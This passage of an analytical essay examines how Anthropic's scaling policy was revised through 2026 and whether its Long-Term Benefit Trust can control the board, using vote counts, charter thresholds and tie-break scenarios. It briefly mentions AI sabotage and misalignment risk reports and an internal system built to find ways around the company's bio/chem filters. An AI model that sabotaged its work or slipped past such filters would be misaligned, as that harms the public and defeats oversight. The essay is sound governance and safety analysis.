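| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
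| Sabotage by an AI system | No category of its own | A new category |
| Main reports | On each model's capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on the models together, plus a Roadmap of goals |

The change to the research thresholds also came at a convenient moment for Anthropic. On February 10, two weeks before it released Version 3.0 of the policy, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and this requirement.

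Anthropic did not use this to avoid the work, at least at first. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its announcement. Risk Reports have since taken over much of that analysis, and the company now decides for itself how strong the argument must be before it goes ahead.

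#### Who wrote it and who was consulted

Williams and Freund write that Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. The rules required the formal proposal to come from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In a long published explanation, Karnofsky called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version. He also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, and argued that no one could currently achieve the highest level of security.

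Some critics dispute the word "implied", and the text of version 2.2 partly supports them. It explicitly says that Anthropic "will pause training" if a model in training matches one that needs the ASL-3 security standard and the standard is not in place. But the old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote, where most readers probably missed it. If a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The first version had reserved this exception for an "extreme emergency", and version 2.0 made it much broader.

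The Trust probably had three trustees when the rewrite took effect, too few for a decision of this size. Anthropic had announced one of them, Cuéllar, only five weeks earlier. A rewrite this large must have taken longer than that to prepare, so Anthropic may well have also consulted the two departing trustees, Bahl and Robinson.

The trustees did gain a new power in version 3.0. In version 2.2, the escape clause is a footnote to the rule on policy changes, so using it would presumably have meant amending the policy, and the trustees would have had only a right to be consulted. Version 3.0 made the argument about competitors a normal part of the policy, but gave the trustees a veto over the cases that rely on it most. They may have bargained for this veto, but anyone drafting the policy could have thought of it.

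### What critics and defenders made of version 3.0

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They mainly worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and a real pause would have been a credible warning that the danger was serious. Anthropic will not get the same reaction if it reports that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead anyway.

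Williams and Freund also worry that other companies could copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reporting. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on the same idea. The new reporting still depends largely on trusting Anthropic, since the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund would have liked more promises that would place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability. They add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

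In the company's favour, they point out that it kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises for the future. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose protections are demonstrably better, if it can do so at comparable cost. They particularly like that Risk Reports cover models used only internally and explain why the company decided to proceed, which no other leading developer did in a structured way.

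Their overall judgment depends on an argument about honesty. As they see it, Anthropic had three options:

- Keep the promise and actually pause, at the price of falling behind.
- Keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.
- Drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures.

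They prefer the last because it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company will not follow.

This is a good argument if one accepts that Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund say they already thought a pause unlikely. But that is a judgment about the company's governance as well as its market. A promise to pause would be worth having if the trustees and the directors they elect could reliably hold the company to its policy, so observers who doubted the promise were in effect also doubting the Trust.

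Anthropic had at least one other option, which was to keep the promise until a competitor actually forced it to reconsider, and to require the trustees' approval for any exception. The company would still have been tempted to play down the risk it was adding, but it has the same temptation under version 3.0, where the same argument can justify a release. The main drawback would have been commercial uncertainty, since investors and customers could not have known in advance whether the trustees would agree.

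The argument was still going on in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange that month between the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin listed nine things that made it hard to tell what kind of company Anthropic was. One was that version 3.0 abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Another was that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to meet its legal obligations has, according to Calvin, no binding provisions on internal use of its models.

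In a long reply, summarized by Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He answered the list with examples of what Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage, such as supporting California's AI safety law and filtering biological questions aggressively. He argued that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier itself. This explains why he might not want to be bound to stop, but it does not really answer Calvin. A commitment is useful because it removes flexibility when the company would most like to have it. Amodei is also one of the two people who must propose any change to the policy, and he sits on the board that approves changes.

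Anthropic has met at least three of the Roadmap's goals so far, even though the Roadmap isn't binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its public reward program combined. It completed the goal on October 6, after comparing the system's results with those of reward programs it ran between April and September. By early April it had met two others, which were to launch a set of ambitious security projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. These show that the company takes the Roadmap seriously when the work is feasible. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if meeting a goal meant delaying a profitable model.

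### Four more revisions in under five months

Anthropic then revised the new policy four times by July 8, 2026, roughly once every five weeks.

Version 3.1, on April 2, mostly clarified the policy. It specified that the threshold for automated research concerns the pace of progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers. It also stated that the company remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it, though this permission does not replace the old promise. Anthropic credited readers with noticing both ambiguities.

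Version 3.2 came on April 29 and gave the trustees a say over outside reviews and a right to regular briefings. Weeks earlier, Williams and Freund had complained that independent review of Risk Reports happened only under very narrow conditions. The revision partly addressed that complaint, though Anthropic did not say what had prompted the change.

On May 26, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and adjusted the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

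Version 3.4, dated July 8, is harder to classify. Anthropic now has to mark where it has redacted the public version of a Risk Report, which helps readers. But it no longer has to share the fully unredacted version with all staff who have regular security clearance, only with at least 200 employees. Anthropic relies on these employees to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. The same revision changed the automated research threshold again. Anthropic has now altered its definition of that danger in four of the seven revisions since the start of 2025 (versions 2.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4).

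None of these changes is alarming on its own, and several are improvements. Together they were a lot of work for the people who are supposed to be consulted. A few trustees, all with other careers, had to consider a complete rewrite and then four sets of amendments, some highly technical.

### What the trustees have said in public

When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But when it announced Fontaine's appointment, and later Cuéllar's, it mentioned only the Trust's role in selecting directors and giving advice.

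Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, has described the job even more narrowly. When the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that the Trust's role "is to appoint directors" who will responsibly balance the company's obligations to stockholders and the public. A sentence from a press release about a new director is weak evidence of how the trustees see their job. But if they do see it this way, they might think it improper to comment on policy at all, and leave policy to the directors they have chosen.

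The trustees also have a regular place to give their views, in a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year. In a foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, says she would not expect anyone to take its progress on faith. The report assesses that progress under five goals, the second of which is that AI safety becomes a universal practice backed by law. Anthropic argues that it cannot commit to the strictest safeguards on its own because something very close to this is missing.

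The commentary is at most two pages long, which leaves little room to discuss five policy revisions in a single year along with anything else the trustees want to raise. It also appears in a company publication, so praise in it is weak evidence. Satisfied trustees would write something positive, but so might trustees who had lost an argument in private and saw no point in reopening it. Criticism, especially of a named revision, would be much more informative, because trustees who must keep working with the company have little reason to publish it lightly.

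### What the lack of recorded objections shows

The lack of recorded objections is stronger evidence that there were none if an objection would probably have become public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider initially sees a 30% chance that the trustees opposed version 3.0. If such opposition becomes public 80% of the time, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 8%. If it becomes public only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. The second case seems much closer to the truth for Anthropic's notes, since they omit the trustees' views even when the trustees might have been pleased.

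The simplest explanation is that the trustees agreed with the changes. This is quite plausible for version 3.0, since Williams and Freund studied it as outsiders and came to agree with it. It is somewhat less convincing for version 2.2, because the published reason does not adequately address the risk of an employee leaking the weights publicly.

Another possibility is that the trustees had influence in private. The best evidence is version 3.2, which did little except strengthen the Trust, and the veto that came with version 3.0. Anthropic would have had no obvious reason to make either change if it considered the trustees a formality. But both changes concern how the trustees oversee Risk Reports, and neither restores the promise to pause. Even if the trustees secured these changes, they may have failed to save that promise, which mattered more, or never tried to.

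Alternatively, the trustees may be too weak for their objections to matter. The watchdog site AI Lab Watch made the general case in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complaining that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. The policy changes do not settle this, because none of the seven revisions is publicly known to be a case in which the board wanted a change and the trustees firmly opposed it.

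The trustees might also have known too little to object. This could have happened even to careful trustees if they were busy and had a long draft, a short deadline and a reassuring summary from the staff who wrote the draft. It seems more likely for version 2.2, where the whole change was in a footnote, than for version 3.0, where the removal of the promise to pause would have been hard to miss.

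These explanations can all be partly true, and which ones apply can vary between revisions. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Trustees explain in their own words why they accepted a particular change |
| Influence in private | Early drafts are weaker than the final text, and the trustees' comments account for the difference |
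| Weakness | The trustees object in writing and the board adopts the draft unchanged |
| Too little information | The trustees receive the draft late, or see only a summary |
| A narrow view of the job | The trustees decline to comment and refer the question to the directors |

Anthropic and the trustees hold nearly all of this evidence. Former trustees could supply some of it, if their agreements with the company allow them to. If the trustees later order an outside review that management did not want, or refuse to approve a Risk Report, it will be much harder to argue that the Trust is weak. If they never use these powers, that will be ambiguous in the same way as the missing objections.

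Even a short statement from the trustees with each new version of the policy would clear up much of this. Anthropic could presumably include one, since its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned.

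## The power to elect directors, and whether it controls their votes

The directors had a vote on each of these revisions and the trustees did not. But the trustees elect some of the directors, and by April 2026 they had chosen a majority of the board. If that let the trustees control how the board votes, they could stop any change to the scaling policy, even though the policy itself gives them only a right to be consulted.

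### How Class T stock elects and removes directors

At most companies, the same stockholders vote on every director. Anthropic's charter instead reserves some seats for particular classes of stock. The Trust owns all the Class T stock, so nobody else can vote on the Class T seats. To fill one, the trustees agree on a candidate and vote the Trust's stock for that person, who joins the board with one vote like any other director. To remove a Class T director, they vote the same stock, and the seat stays empty until they fill it. The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026 and has held one since, as loops notes. This didn't change its power, because one share is still the whole class.

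Under Delaware law, the stockholders who elect a director can usually remove that director without giving a reason, and this applies to the trustees and the directors they elect. The trustees have no such power over directors in the other seats.

An unpublished contract may have limited the Trust's choice of directors. The charter of September 2026 implied that the Trust was a party to a Voting Agreement, and loops thought this agreement might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Private companies commonly use such agreements to reserve board seats for founders and investors, and end them when they go public, so this one may have been routine. But the right to elect four directors gives the Trust much less power if a contract determines who they are.

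#### The phase-in

The Trust's power to elect directors grew in stages. The original design was for a board of five, and Morley and colleagues explain that the Trust could elect one director at first, then two, and eventually three. Each step depended on the passage of time or on how much money the company had raised. Anthropic promised in September 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, regardless of how much the company raised.

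Anthropic gave two reasons for going slowly. It wanted a chance to correct an experimental structure before the Trust had full power. It also thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that checks become more important as the company matures and affects more outsiders. Linking the Trust's power to fundraising fits the second reason quite well, since an AI company that has raised more money can usually build more powerful models.

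The milestones gave the trustees the right to elect directors, but the trustees still had to use it. One milestone ran from the date the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total. By November 2024 the company had raised about $13.7 billion, and the Trust had elected one director. The trustees may have been free to fill more seats long before they did, depending on when the board made its determination.

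Even a majority might not have been enough for some decisions. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either 61% of the directors or the preferred investors' own director to approve certain matters, which Anthropic listed in an unpublished agreement. A Trust majority of three on a five-seat board would have been only 60%. There is no sign that changes to the scaling policy were on that list, and by September 2026 the charter no longer contained the rule.

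### The Trust's appointments

The Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023. Anthropic announced the appointment of Jay Kreps eight months later. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman asked why the appointment had taken so long and how the trustees had picked Kreps.

| Director | Announced | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 29, 2024 | Co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent |
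| Reed Hastings | May 28, 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | February 13, 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a former deputy White House chief of staff |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 14, 2026 | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. By early October, the trustees had still not appointed a replacement.

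All four people on this list have run or helped to run large organizations, and none is a specialist in AI safety. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, reviewing the Trust's record during 2026, quotes Stein-Perlman's worry that the Trust had lost its own AI safety experts and was also putting people from other fields on the board. That worry is reasonable, particularly for the scaling policy. But Anthropic credits Narasimhan with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Someone with that experience may recognize when a company is lowering a standard just before it has to meet it, even if they know very little about AI models.

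### Who sat on the board for each revision

Version 3.0, which dropped the general promise to pause, took effect on February 24, 2026, eleven days after Liddell's appointment. Anthropic named the other five directors when it announced Liddell:

- Dario Amodei
- Daniela Amodei
- Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred investors had elected
- Jay Kreps
- Reed Hastings

The Trust chose Kreps and Hastings, and probably Liddell, although Anthropic mentioned the Trust's part in the first two appointments and not in Liddell's. Because the Amodeis and Razavi fill the three seats that belong to other stockholders, loops infers that the Trust chose Liddell. Kingston at first drew the same conclusion, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as a Trust appointee instead of Liddell.

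Either way, the Trust had almost certainly chosen exactly three of the six directors in office when version 3.0 took effect. When Narasimhan became the seventh director in April, Anthropic wrote that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board". A majority of seven is at least four, so the Trust must have chosen at least three of the previous six. If it had chosen four, it would have had a majority before Narasimhan arrived, and "now" would make little sense.

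The board must have voted somewhat earlier, on a date Anthropic has not published. If it voted before Liddell joined, there were only five directors and the Trust had probably chosen two. Either way, the Trust's appointees lacked a majority to defeat version 3.0 by themselves. If Liddell had already joined, the Trust's three appointees could have produced a tie on the six-member board, which might have been enough to block the new version. But by September the charter let the chief executive break ties, and it may already have done so in February. The Trust's appointees may also all have supported the new version.

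The same count is possible for the other revisions. The table uses the day each version took effect, but the board may have had different members on the day it voted.

| Version | Took effect | Directors in office | Chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 6 | 3 |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 6 | 3 |
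| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 7 | 4 |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 6 | 3 |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 6 | 3 |

Version 2.2 of the policy stopped the security standard from covering many of Anthropic's own employees. When it passed, the Trust had chosen only one of the four directors, and Hastings didn't join the board until two weeks later. The Trust therefore can't have controlled that decision through the directors.

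The Trust's appointees made up a majority of the sitting board for 38 days, from April 14 to May 22, 2026. The only revision to take effect in that time, version 3.2, gave the trustees the right to demand outside reviews and regular briefings. One would expect this if a board majority gave the trustees real influence, but it is a single case and there are other explanations. Outside critics had been asking for more independent review, and version 3.0 had already given the trustees a veto over some Risk Reports when their appointees were not a majority. It is unclear whether version 3.3 should count as a second case, because it took effect four days after Kreps left but the board could have approved it before then.

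### Four seats of seven since the listing

Anthropic's stock offering closed on November 20, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, based on the final prospectus, that the Trust still elects four of the seven directors. The Trust had held rights to four seats since February, under the charter Anthropic used as a private company, so the listing did not change its number of seats.

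Before the listing, the preferred investors had the sole right to fill one of the other three seats. They lost that right, and the co-founders now decide who fills all three through their Class F share.

The Trust's appointees have a one-seat majority, four to three, on a board of seven. The earlier plan had been three to two on a board of five. If one Class T director disagrees with the others, the rest no longer form a majority.

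The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October, describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. This counts empty seats, so the Trust can have its full legal rights and still have chosen only half the people who vote. The cover also states that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for exceptions.

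Zinner reports one such exception, an additional approval requirement for one of the four seats. Its effect depends on who gives the approval and when. If the other Class T directors give it, the requirement is close to a formality. If the co-founders give it, or a committee on which they have strong influence, the Trust can fill only three seats freely. The co-founders also fill three, and the last seat goes to someone both the Trust and the co-founders can accept.

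An approval of that second kind would make the director in the shared seat the swing vote on any question that divided the two sides. The Trust could probably still remove that director, but it would then need approval for the replacement, and if the approval never came, the board would stay at three against three. The director would therefore have less reason to worry about the trustees' opinion than the Trust's other three directors would. There may still be a good reason for the rule, because a director whom both sides trust could be very useful in a crisis and less likely to vote with either side out of habit.

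#### Committees

*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, explains that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group controls the election of directors. This exempts Anthropic from some requirements, including the requirement to have an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee.

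It is slightly odd that the Trust's control of the board allows one of the company's top executives to sit there. According to Zinner, the trustees must also give the committee advance notice when they appoint a new trustee. So an executive whose work the Trust is supposed to help check can hear about a new trustee before the appointment and presumably has time to object.

The board's safety and risk committee favours the Trust more than the full board does. KSL lists the committee's members as of October as Narasimhan and Liddell, and the Trust probably chose both. If proposed changes to the scaling policy go to this committee first, two directors who are not employees will have time to study them before the full board votes.

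### From electing directors to controlling the policy

The case that the Trust controls the scaling policy goes roughly like this:

1. The board must approve any change to the policy.
2. The Trust elects most of the board.
3. The Trust can replace directors who ignore it.
4. Therefore, the Trust can stop any change it opposes.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to fill the board and block important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Since the Class T stock has no general vote, any power to block decisions probably works mostly through the directors. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 that Anthropic filed four days later, expects the founders to largely run the company as long as they hold the Class F share.

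The board must approve amendments to the policy, but management can reinterpret the wording or lower a Roadmap goal without a board vote, and in those cases it makes no difference who elected the directors.

The Trust elects most of the board when every seat is full. Every seat was full for 38 days up to early October 2026. The trustees have a lot of control over this because they fill the empty seats.

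#### Directors do not take orders

A director owes legal duties to the company and all its stockholders, even if only one class of stock elected that director. A Class T director who honestly concludes that a change to the policy strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation should vote for it, even if every trustee objects. A director who voted against it only because the trustees said to would not be exercising independent judgment, and might have to defend that vote in court.

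*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's S-1 denies the Trust and its trustees any authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence", with most directors accountable to the Trust as well as to stockholders.

The trustees' inability to dictate votes weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a person who owns 60% of an ordinary company can't legally order its directors around either, yet clearly controls it. Such an owner picks directors who already agree with the plan, the directors know who can remove them, and open disagreements are rare. The law would likewise let the trustees choose directors who care about the policy, tell them when a proposal looks dangerous, and decline to keep those who show poor judgment. Directors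 of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion, so a Class T director whom the trustees persuaded could vote against a profitable change without breaching any duty.

The trustees differ from a majority owner mainly in how they are likely to behave. An owner with billions of dollars at stake follows the company closely and has firm views about what it should do. The trustees have other careers and no money in the company. If Shah's narrow description of the job is a guide, they choose directors with care and then leave them alone. The Trust would then affect the scaling policy mainly through its choice of who sits on the board, often made a year or more before a particular change comes up.

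The threat of removal may not worry these directors much. Hastings is a billionaire and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies, so neither needs the seat. Losing it publicly over a safety dispute would embarrass them, but it would probably embarrass Anthropic more. Directors who don't need their seats are well placed to resist pressure from management as well as from the trustees.

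#### Removing a director is not enough

Removal also helps less than expected when a vote is imminent. Suppose management proposes to weaken the policy and all three directors in the general seats support the proposal. This is fairly likely, since the chief executive must propose any change and is one of the directors. All seven seats are full. Vote counts below are written with the number in favour first.

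| Class T directors who support the change | Vote as things stand | If the Trust removes them and leaves the seats empty | If the Trust replaces them with opponents of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3–4, fails | Not needed | Not needed |
| One | 4–3, passes | 3–3, a tie | 3–4, fails |
| Two | 5–2, passes | 3–2, passes | 3–4, fails |

The trustees need all four Class T directors to vote against the change. If two of them support it, removing both does not change the outcome, because the remaining directors still favor the change three to two. The trustees also have to find replacements quickly, and finding good directors is slow. The Trust took eight months longer than planned to elect Kreps, and then left that seat empty for more than four months.

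The trustees can shorten this by keeping a list of people who have agreed to serve at short notice. They can legitimately choose someone whose views they already know, but they should not ask a candidate to promise a vote in advance, because a director has to decide on the evidence after joining. Still, a director who joins on Wednesday and votes on a forty-page revision on Friday will not be well informed, and the other directors could fairly point that out.

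If the trustees act after the vote, the process takes more steps. They first have to replace enough directors to create a new majority, which then has to restore the old text. Under the policy, however, a change starts with a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have just proposed the opposite. The board could insist, because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss one who refuses, but a dismissal over a safety policy would be extraordinary. OpenAI's board had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but agreed to reinstate him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

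Meanwhile, the weaker rule would be in force. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days after version 2.2 took effect. Even if the trustees had controlled the board and begun replacing directors on the day of the change, they would almost certainly not have finished before the release. How much such a delay matters depends on the change. Anthropic could return to more frequent Risk Reports at any time with little lasting harm, but restoring stricter security rules would not recover model weights stolen while the rules were weaker.

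#### Late notice

All of this depends on the trustees knowing about a change in advance, and the policy guarantees them no minimum notice. With a month's warning, they could talk to the Class T directors, ask for a delay and, in an extreme case, look for replacements, but a day would leave time for little more than phone calls.

The Class T directors could solve much of this problem. They should receive the board's papers before a vote, and the trustees could ask them to say when a policy revision appears on the agenda. Directors have duties of confidentiality, but the trustees already have broad rights to information from the company, so Anthropic would find it hard to object in principle to directors telling them. The directors could also postpone a vote until the trustees have had enough time, which takes four of the seven. This may be the most useful thing a Class T majority can do, because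 a director can vote for more time before deciding on the proposal.

So the argument works when the board is full, the trustees hear about the change early, and all four of their directors agree with them. But those directors would then vote against the change anyway, so the trustees would hardly need the power of removal. The argument is weakest when management has persuaded at least one of the Trust's own appointees that the change is sensible, which is when a check would matter most.

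### The board of October 2026

In early October 2026 the board had six directors and an empty Class T seat. loops lists them as follows:

- The Trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.
- The common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- The preferred investors had elected Razavi.

Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie only if they were a director, as Dario Amodei is, and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

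Suppose that Amodei proposed to weaken the scaling policy, that the other two directors outside the Trust's seats agreed, and that all three Class T directors, everyone the Trust had put on the board, voted against it. The vote would be tied at three to three, and Amodei would pass the change by casting a second, tie-breaking vote. If the empty seat were filled by a fourth Class T director who also opposed the change, it would fail by three votes to four.

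The tie-break made the vacancy much more dangerous. By default, a Delaware board acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting, so a proposal with three votes out of six fails and the old policy stays in place. Without the tie-break, the Trust's three directors could have blocked a change, though they could not have passed one. With it, they needed a fourth vote from Razavi or one of the Amodeis to block one. If they had wanted to restore a stricter rule and Amodei had opposed it, that proposal would also have failed.

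The exception for conflicts of interest probably would not have helped. Amodei owns a large amount of Anthropic stock, which might gain value if a weaker policy let the company release models faster. But so would everybody else's stock, and the law does not usually treat an interest that all stockholders share as a conflict. A vote on Amodei's pay or dismissal would be different.

A vote of this kind quite likely never took place. Version 3.4 is the only revision between Kreps's departure on May 22 and October that the board clearly approved with six directors, and Anthropic has not published the vote count. Still, the trustees left themselves exposed to such a vote for at least four and a half months. loops reasonably thought they "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

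#### After the listing

It is unclear whether the board vacancy or the tie-break rule survived the listing. KSL's story of October 27 mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no successor to Kreps. Zinner found a vacancy in the final prospectus, but it was among the trustees, not on the board. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing and could have kept the tie-break rule, changed it or dropped it.

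The table shows what would happen if every sitting Class T director opposed a change and all three other directors supported it.

| | Chief executive still breaks ties | No tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps's seat still empty | Passes | Fails |
| Kreps's seat filled | Fails | Fails |

The change passes in only one of the four cases, but that case was the actual position in October, and it could easily recur. If one of the Trust's directors resigned, fell ill or developed a conflict of interest, the Trust would have three directors against three. If the tie-break is still in the charter, the chief executive would then decide every evenly split vote until the trustees found a replacement.

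The extra approval required for one of the four seats could make this worse. If that seat is empty and whoever holds the approval sides with management, that person could keep it empty by rejecting the Trust's candidates. The chief executive would then still have the final say on the scaling policy, even though the trustees have the right to elect a majority of the board. A short clause in the charter could prevent this by suspending the tie-break whenever a Class T seat is vacant.

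## The stockholders' power to override the Trust before the 2026 listing

The trustees' influence through the board depends on the Class T stock. But from the start, a large enough group of Anthropic's other stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If that was easy to do, trustees who used their power to choose directors to defend the scaling policy could have lost that power.

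### Three ways to amend the Trust

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make an amendment that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. All three applied to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company.

| Who had to agree | When it was available | Trustees' consent |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | Throughout | Needed |
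| The trustees and the directors | Until the Trust could elect a majority of the board | Needed |
| A supermajority of stockholders | Throughout, but the required share grew | Not needed |

The designers did not explain why the trustees and directors lost the ability to amend the Trust without the stockholders. The likely reason is that trustees who elect most of the board could otherwise choose sympathetic directors and agree with them to enlarge the Trust's powers. Under the charter's timetable, the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024. After that, even a change that the trustees and the whole board wanted would have needed the stockholders' approval.

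A supermajority of stockholders could override the Trust. Anthropic presented this power as a compromise in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It wanted a structure that nobody could get around when the stakes were high, but it also thought that people rarely get something so new right on the first try. Morley and colleagues more bluntly called the override a failsafe that protects stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions.

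Trustees would usually have no reason to oppose fixing an honest drafting mistake, so the company could fix most mistakes with their consent. The override is needed mainly when the trustees refuse, and a serious dispute over safety is one of the more obvious reasons they might.

Anthropic intended the required supermajority to grow because it expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience with the Trust, and because it expected the stakes to rise as its technology became more powerful. The trustees would therefore have the least protection in the early years, when they also had the least power.

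### The thresholds in the charter

Neither account said how large the supermajority was. Stein-Perlman found figures in the charter in June 2024 and published them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter called the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could reach it by winning a separate vote in each of three groups or by winning a large enough share of all the votes together.

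The groups reflect how a private company raises money. Founders and employees generally hold common stock. Outside investors buy preferred stock in funding rounds named by letter, and its holders are usually paid first if the company fails or is sold. Anthropic's first such round, Series A, was in 2021.

| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Group by group (all three needed)** | | |
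| Voting common stock held by the founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| All other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Or all votes together** | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The count of all votes excluded the Trust's Class T stock, so the trustees could not use it to vote against an override. It also excluded preferred stock without voting rights.

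The higher thresholds applied one year after the Trust's phase-in finished. The last stage of the phase-in was due eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had reached the $6 billion fundraising milestone, or on May 24, 2027 at the latest. That stage came in November 2024, so the board probably made its determination in about March of that year. If Anthropic had struggled to raise money, the higher thresholds might not have applied until May 2028. The March 2025 charter still had the same figures.

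Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" was "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter's rules, and wondered whether it referred to the trust agreement instead. The phrase fits the charter badly, because bare majorities of the three groups were enough until November 2025. Anthropic had also written that the thresholds would rise as the Trust's power phased in, but they rose only once, a year after the phase-in had finished.

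#### The directors' vote

Stockholders could change the Trust's rights in the charter only if at least 75% of the board also agreed. That meant four directors on a full board of five, or six on a full board of seven, so two directors could block a change either way.

This rule gave the Trust's stock much more protection than the scaling policy has. With seven directors in office, the trustees need four of them to stop a change to the policy, but two could have stopped a charter amendment that took away the trustees' Class T rights. Stein-Perlman expected the rule to give the Trust "tons of independence" once it elected three of five directors.

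This protection was weaker in June 2024, when the board had four members and the Trust had chosen one of them, Jay Kreps. If the rule counted only sitting directors, the other three made up exactly 75% of the board and could have outvoted him. As Stein-Perlman noted, the rule protected the Trust against changes to the charter but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement, which was not public.

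### Who could block an override

If an override needs a share T of the votes, holders of more than 1 − T can block it. At a threshold of 75% that means more than 25% of the votes, and at 85% more than 15%. Because the charter counted all outstanding shares, not voting had the same effect as voting against.

Stockholders could reach the threshold in two ways, so opponents had to block both. In an invented example with 100 votes, the founders have 40, the Series A investors 20 and the other preferred investors 40. Before November 2025, an override needed at least 21 votes from the founders, 11 from Series A and 21 from the others, or 53 in total. Afterwards it needed at least 30, 10 and 30, or 70 in total. Both totals are well below the 75% and 85% required when all votes are counted together.

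The table shows three groups of opponents under the later rules.

| Votes against the override | All votes together | Group by group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from the other preferred investors | 84% in favour, fails | That group is 60% in favour, fails | Blocked |
| 10 from founders and 6 from Series A | 84% in favour, fails | Founders 75%, Series A 70%, others 100%, passes | Override succeeds |
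| All 40 from the founders | 60% in favour, fails | No founder votes in favour, fails | Blocked |

So whether 16% of the votes was enough to block an override depended on who held them. Founders who voted together could always block the group-by-group route. They could also block the other route if they held more than 15% of all votes, which seems likely for seven founders of a company that had given its largest investors no votes. In that case, outside investors could not have overridden the Trust without the support of at least some founders.

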